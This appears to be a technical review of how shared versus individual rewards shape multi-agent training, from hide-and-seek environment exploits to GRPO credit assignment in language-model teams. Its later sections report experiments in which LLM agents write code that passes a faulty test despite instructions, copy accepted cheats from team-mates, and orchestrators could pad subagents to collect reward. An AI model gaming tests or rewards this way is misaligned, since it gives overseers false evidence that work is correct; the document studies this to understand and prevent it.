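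The network design also affects how quickly an exploit spreads. In the main experiments, all the agents used the same network parameters, so one agent's experience of surfing improved every seeker's policy. Agents with separate parameters went through the same six stages but needed more training experience. A shared reward is therefore not the only possible reason for a whole team to pick up an exploit.

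Sharing reward makes a bigger difference when an exploit requires one agent to lose some of its own. Suppose a team of three hiders trains on the team-spirit formula, and one of them can push a ramp out of the play area. Doing so reduces its own reward by 10, counting both the penalty and its benefit from being better hidden, while its two team-mates gain 30 in total. It will learn to do this only if the exchange rate is below 3, which for three agents means τ above 0.6.

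A penalty that deters selfish agents can therefore fail once they share reward. At τ = 0, the hider has no incentive to remove the ramp. At τ = 1, it does, because the team as a whole gains 20, and the designer would have to increase the penalty by more than 20 to deter it. A designer who raises team spirit during training should check penalties against the gain to the team as well as the gain to the agent that incurs them.

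Low team spirit encourages other exploits. Suppose a different flaw lets a hider pull a box out of a finished fort and hide behind it, gaining 10 for itself but costing its two team-mates 20 in total. Its signal changes by

10(1 − τ) − 10τ/3

which is positive when τ is below 0.75. Between 0.6 and 0.75, training rewards both the sacrifice and the theft, so an intermediate mix can be vulnerable to exploits of both types. Hide-and-seek's actual reward does not encourage the theft, because a hider gets −1 whenever a seeker can see one of its team-mates.

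### Evidence on the reward mix

Baker and colleagues did not report varying the reward mix. However, they did train agents in one-a-side games, where individual and team reward are the same. In all of the versions below, agents and objects started in random positions:

| Agents on each team | Walls | Boxes | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Random | 3 to 9, random shapes | 6 |
| 1 | Random | 3 to 9, random shapes | 6 |
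| 1 | Random | 7, fixed shapes | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | None | 3 to 9, random shapes | 4 |
| 1 | None | 3 to 9, random shapes | 2 |

Lone seekers learned to surf, and lone hiders learned to defend against it, so neither behaviour required sharing reward with team-mates. These results do not show whether sharing reward would make surfing appear sooner or more often. In the games without walls, lone hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields, while larger teams reached later stages. Teamwork may explain this difference, but varying the number of agents also made training more diverse, which generally helped agents reach later stages.

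How far the agents progressed also depended on the learning method. They never reached the fourth stage when trained with batches a quarter of the usual size or smaller, and they did not get past the third in the time allowed when the critic saw only what the agents could see. Large batches and a central critic are among the standard ways to cope with a noisy team reward, so methods that help a team learn from shared reward can also help it find flaws in the environment.

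The clearest case of a shared reward supporting an exploit comes from a different kind of training, in which one agent sets challenges for two others. In a robotics experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, an adversary changed the resistance of a robot's joints while a protagonist and an antagonist each learned to control the robot. The adversary and the antagonist both received more reward as the antagonist's lead over the protagonist grew, and the protagonist had the opposite goal. The designers wanted challenges that were hard but solvable for the protagonist.

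The adversary appeared to recognise which agent it was dealing with. It made the task easier for the antagonist and applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist, and training failed. The researchers did not fully establish how it told the two apart. The antagonist may have learned to return to positions in which the adversary could recognise it. The protagonist had a strong incentive to resist but no control over the forces, so competition did not correct the problem. The account gives no results for the same system with separate rewards, so the shared reward is a plausible explanation, but its effect has not been measured.

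No known experiment varies the reward mix and counts the environment exploits that result. Hide-and-seek would suit such an experiment, since Baker and colleagues released the environment's code and its exploits are already familiar. Researchers could give each agent an individual reward based on what it sees or who sees it, train teams at several values of τ, and record when surfing and the other exploits appear.

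The main obstacle is the amount of training. Baker and colleagues' standard setup took 132 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage. At the same speed, 380 million episodes would take about four days. Testing five values of τ three times each would require 15 such runs, and three runs per value might still be too few to measure how often a rare exploit appears.

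## Teams of language models

When language models train as a team, they usually work on tasks whose final answer a program can check, such as maths problems. Several models, or several copies of one model, work on the task together, and the score for their answer is used to train them all. Team reward is easy to define in this setting, but individual reward is harder because a single plan or message has no score of its own.

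### From a final score to a training signal

Many of these systems use *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. For a single model, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it, the method works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task.
2. A checker scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
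4. The algorithm makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. GRPO uses the group's average as the baseline, so it needs no critic. *Mosaic* (2026) names this as the main difference between GRPO and PPO.

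The simplest version for a team treats the whole team's run as one attempt and gives every agent's text the same advantage. This is full team reward, so an agent that wrote nothing useful still gets an advantage of +1.73 when its team-mates succeed.

Even one agent's attempt can be long enough to make credit assignment difficult. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Only four of the 56 core credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey are for multiple agents.

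### How a training objective encouraged idleness

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, from November 2025, examined lazy agents in the ReMA system. A planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns, with the planner setting subtasks and the reasoner carrying them out. Both are the same network with different instructions. Training gave every turn the same advantage, based on the final answer. The reasoning agent often learned to return blank text or repeat the plan, so the planner did almost all the work.

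To measure idleness, the researchers blocked the network's attention to one agent's message and compared its predictions for the next message with and without the block. A small difference meant that the blocked message had hardly mattered.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence on what followed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

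The researchers trace the problem to a term that divides each attempt's signal by its number of turns. They took this term from earlier work, which used it to stop long attempts from dominating training. Suppose two attempts start the same way and both succeed, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn in the shorter attempt gets half of its attempt's signal, while each turn in the longer one gets a sixth. The update therefore reinforces the choice that led to the shorter attempt three times as strongly. Early in training, attempts with an idle agent did take fewer turns.

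The paper also says that the term penalises short failures less than long ones. Its formula implies the opposite, because a penalty divided by two is larger than the same penalty divided by six. The bias towards fewer turns should therefore apply only to attempts that score above average.

This idleness was not free-riding, since work was no burden to the reasoning agent. Dr. MAMR, the researchers' remedy, removes the division by turns and adds credit for messages that influence the next step, with the credit averaged over similar messages in other attempts. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, with a reward that depends on whether doing so made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

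| Training | Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, 7-billion-parameter model | The same, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

With the original objective, two agents did worse than one. In a further test of the smaller model on four of the benchmarks, the full remedy averaged 50.0%. The average fell to 45.0% when the researchers restored the division by turns, to 43.6% when they removed credit for influence, and to 47.2% when they removed restarts. Correcting the objective alone was therefore not enough to match the full remedy.

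Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution because a misleading message can change the next step as much as a helpful one. So the method still relies on the final answer's score to distinguish them.

### Paying a team for its best answer

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams that had no leader, roles or fixed order of speaking. Each agent is a copy of the same small model and works on its own copy of the task. It can send messages to its team-mates at any time and decide when to read theirs. All the agents receive the same reward:

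R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each agent has an allowance of about 8,000 tokens, and the penalty depends on how much of the combined allowance the team uses. A team that succeeds after using 40% of it gets 0.9. A failing team gets 0 and a successful team gets at least 0.75, so a team can never gain by giving up to save tokens. Jha and colleagues penalise token use only in successful teams because penalising it in failing teams would reward them for quitting early.

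GRPO makes the token penalty matter more than its maximum of 0.25 suggests. In a group of eight teams that all succeed, rewards differ only because of token use, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. If four teams get 0.95 and four get 0.93, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four had succeeded, four had failed, and there were no token penalty. Reducing the maximum penalty to 0.05 would not change the advantages in such a group.

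#### The best answer, the sum and the average

Jha and colleagues reject the usual team rewards, the sum and the average of the agents' results. The sum would give a larger team a higher reward simply for its size. The average would reward agents for their own correct answers, so each would tend to work through the whole problem alone and then debate the answer with the others.

The objection to the sum matters little in their own training runs. Every team had four members, so the sum is always four times the average, and GRPO removes that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The objection would matter if an algorithm compared teams of different sizes or did not rescale rewards.

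Scoring a team by its best answer instead of its average can change which team earns more. Suppose one team uses 30% of its tokens and has one correct agent, while another uses 60% and has four. With the best-answer rule, the first team gets 0.925 and the second 0.85. If S were the share of agents with the right answer, the first would get 0.23 and the second 0.85. The best-answer rule therefore discourages agents from repeating a team-mate's work. It also gives an agent no reason to finish once a team-mate can, which is efficient if that team-mate is reliable. Jha and colleagues argue against using the sum or the average, but they did not test this by training teams on either.

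#### Two tasks and their ablations

In the first task, each agent receives one private number, and the team must produce a sorted list of all the numbers. No agent can succeed without hearing from all the others. In the second task, agents search a branching maze of 391 rooms with 27 dead ends, one of which is the exit. Any agent could find the exit alone, but agents can use messages to avoid searching the same branch.

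The researchers trained teams of four for 200 updates. For the maze, they first had the model imitate scripted explorers that announced which branch they were taking and reported empty ones. These are the success rates on new problems:

| Training | Sorted list | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.6% | 84.9% |
| s³ | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 12.5% | 90.6% |
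| Team reward, without messages | – | 70.3% |
| Imitating the team's own successful attempts | 34.9% | – |
| Four copies of an agent trained alone, best result | – | 80.2% |
| s³ without scripted demonstrations | – | 13.5% |

In the sorting task, agents trained on team reward learned to share their numbers. By the end of training, each agent broadcast once in about 80% of teams. Agents trained on individual reward increasingly read their team-mates' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent their own. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, because sharing a number helps only the agent's team-mates.

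A small amount of reward sharing might have been enough to change that incentive. A 50-token message uses about 0.15% of the team's allowance, which reduces a successful agent's reward by about 0.0004. If the other three agents have already shared their numbers, the message can let each of them earn around 0.9. Under the team-spirit formula, the τ needed to make sending worthwhile is then below 0.001. But one number helps nobody while the others stay silent, so a team could remain stuck in silence, much like players in a stag hunt who all forage alone. The experiment compared only the two extremes of the reward mix.

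The maze gives weaker evidence for team reward, because individual reward did equally well. The researchers attribute this to team-mates' reports helping each agent find the exit. But the incentive to share reports is less clear, because the first agent to reach the exit ended the episode and was the only one to earn anything. A report could therefore help a rival win. The scripted demonstrations probably explain much of the cooperation, since the team already succeeded 84.9% of the time before any reinforcement learning.

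Messages themselves clearly helped in the maze. Every agent saw the doors in the same order, so agents that could not communicate tended to take the same first door and did worse when the exit was behind a different one. Agents that could communicate succeeded about equally often wherever the exit was, and they visited far fewer of the same rooms as each other.

The advantage over agents trained alone depended on the size of the group. With four agents, it was 9.4 percentage points but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With six, it was 7.3 points and significant. With sixteen, agents trained alone almost always found the exit anyway. A single agent from an s³ team did 8.3 points worse than one trained alone, so team training had not made agents better at searching by themselves.

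Larger teams make the sorting task harder. If each number has a 95% chance of reaching a given agent, that agent gets all three of the others' numbers 86% of the time in a team of four, but all fifteen only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen. The teams of four kept a clear lead over the alternatives when Jha and colleagues enlarged them to twelve agents, but every method struggled at sixteen. The researchers trained each version only once, so the results do not show how much outcomes vary between training runs.

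### Extra rewards for working in parallel

Moonshot AI used a central coordinator instead. Its model Kimi K2.5 can act as an orchestrator that divides a task among subagents, which are copies of an earlier version of itself. According to the model's announcement, it can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls it the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator.

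The Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system in which only the orchestrator learns. The subagents stay fixed, and the orchestrator treats their replies as observations. The team chose this arrangement because whether the final answer is correct does not show how well each subagent did. With a single learner, there is no reward to divide among agents.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

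R = λ₁ × parallel reward + λ₂ × finish rate + task result

The orchestrator receives the parallel reward for creating subagents. This counters what Moonshot calls *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself instead of learning to delegate. However, an orchestrator could collect this reward by creating many subagents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism" and added a reward for the share of subtasks that subagents complete.

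That second reward can be gamed too. Suppose the orchestrator creates twenty subagents and asks each to look up a fact the orchestrator already has. All of them finish, so both extra rewards go up while the task result stays the same.

Moonshot also limits an episode's *critical steps*. At each stage, these are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage counts as 31. Splitting the 30-step job evenly between two subagents would reduce the count to 16. Adding twenty trivial subagents would leave the count unchanged, so the limit neither rewards nor penalises padding.

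Moonshot's stronger safeguard is to lower λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end padding adds no reward unless it improves the result. This is the same idea as starting with a low team spirit and raising it later, and it has the same risk that an early habit outlasts the reward that produced it. A habit that did not harm the task result would be hard to remove, because the final reward would not discourage it.

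In broad web searches, the swarm scored 79.0% on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These figures describe the finished system, so they do not show how much each reward contributed.

The Avalon-M1 system also rewards the use of more agents. Jha and colleagues report that it adds up rewards over all its agents and penalises organisations that use fewer agents than their budget allows. A single agent given the same number of tokens recovered about three fifths of the system's gain, which means much of the benefit came from more computation.

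### What finer credit costs and gains

Methods that give different agents different credit vary widely in how much computation they need. Those that need the least reuse the attempts that GRPO already collects. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) introduces M-GRPO, a two-level version of GRPO for a main agent that can call a subagent several times. M-GRPO compares each agent's runs only with one another, so each role has its own baseline. Because the number of calls varies between attempts, the method also has to even out the batches. M-GRPO needs no additional runs, but it does not test what would have happened if an agent had written something else.

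Shapley-based methods try to measure each agent's contribution to the team's result. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), combines a team reward for accuracy, an individual reward based on a Shapley-based estimate of the agent's contribution, and a reward for using tools well.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating Shapley values by replaying a successful run with different agents missing. Each replay keeps the original text up to the first turn of a missing agent, and the remaining agents then write new messages. As with any exact Shapley calculation, the computation required rises steeply with the number of agents. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments to show whether the extra information would justify the added computation.

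Counterfactual replay has the clearest measurements. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a team communicating only through recorded text can return to any point in its conversation. The paper's method, C3, generates several alternatives to one message, lets the rest of the team finish from each, and compares the results. In the training experiment, one agent wrote a plan and another wrote the solution. Suppose the first of two plans leads to three correct solutions out of four and the second to one. Their average rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. Each plan's advantage is its own average minus the other's, which gives +0.5 and −0.5.

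The comparison can even save tokens. Two plans with four solutions each make ten messages, while eight independent runs make sixteen. Chen and colleagues compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a critic, and MAGRPO, which gives all agents one group-relative score:

| Method | MATH500 | Average of three maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 85.8% |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 88.0% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 90.9% |

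These are averages over five training runs with answers limited to 512 tokens. In a second comparison, which allowed 2,048 tokens, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 for MAPPO, and used 37% fewer training tokens. That test used different benchmarks and only one training run per method, so it gives much weaker evidence of an improvement.

Replaying a run from alternative messages becomes less informative in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues tested four alternatives for a team's opening message, finished the run four times from each, and checked whether two halves of the data ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It was so low with ten agents mainly because the choice of opening message had little effect on the team's result, so there was almost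 no difference between the alternatives to rank. Testing every message in the ten-agent chain this way would take 160 partial runs per problem.

The method also requires a complete record. If an agent changes a website or database that the researchers cannot restore, a replay no longer shows what a different message would have led to. Within these limits, replay seems most worthwhile for short chains where early messages matter. The s³ teams learned to sort their numbers without individual credit, through training that compared eight whole teams on each problem.

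### Cheating after a team-mate's example

Language-model agents also learn from what they read during a task, without any change to their weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program fails. The instructions prohibited code written specifically to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required, which is the software equivalent of an environment exploit.

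Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents working in teams had a shared file that showed what their team-mates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw a team-mate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The example accounts for only part of the gap between 7% and 94%. The team instructions also stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. In these first teams, the agents' exposure depended on what their team-mates did, so problems that made cheating more likely could have exaggerated the effect.

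A later experiment avoided both difficulties by planting cheats in the record and keeping the instructions the same:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

One example therefore had a large effect on all three models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

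Evidence supports two ways an accepted cheat could influence other agents: it suggests that the rule does not apply, and it shows them code that works. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code stayed visible. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code remained visible and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it still cheated.

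Warnings worked better if they came before a cheat was accepted. After an honest team-mate had warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label a cheat as accepted or rejected, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted. In a separate test with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

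Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents.

Similar spread has occurred outside these tests. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents working on mathematical proofs found fraudulent ones in a shared library while looking for good techniques. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board in July 2026 were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The public account by METR, an independent evaluator, covers the OpenAI agents'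 behaviour and reasoning but not the reward used to train them.

### Spread by example and selection by reward

Vaid's agents had fixed networks, so no reward changed them during the experiments. The results show that cheating can spread through a team without a shared reward, but not which reward mix would encourage it.

Cheating that spreads by example may also fade when the example disappears. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated.

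Training can make cheating last by changing the network's weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe earlier work at Anthropic in which models discovered how to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. Training and imitation between models can also reinforce each other. If a developer trains new models on a team's accepted work, cheats that spread by example become training data. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting harm.

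The reward mix would matter if teams trained on a problem with a faulty test. Suppose eight teams attempt the problem under s³'s reward, and in two of them an agent passes by cheating. Ignoring the token penalty, GRPO assigns an advantage of +1.73 to everything those two teams wrote, including the message that shared the cheat and any message that objected to it. Everything the six honest teams wrote gets −0.58, including any warnings that prevented cheating.

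Under individual reward, only the cheaters' own text would get a positive advantage, so each agent would have a reason to find a cheat but less reason to share it. Under s³'s reward, one cheater is enough for the whole team to succeed, and members that pass on the cheat or keep quiet about it get the same reward as the one that uses it. Counting the agents that cheat could therefore make full team reward look safer than it is.
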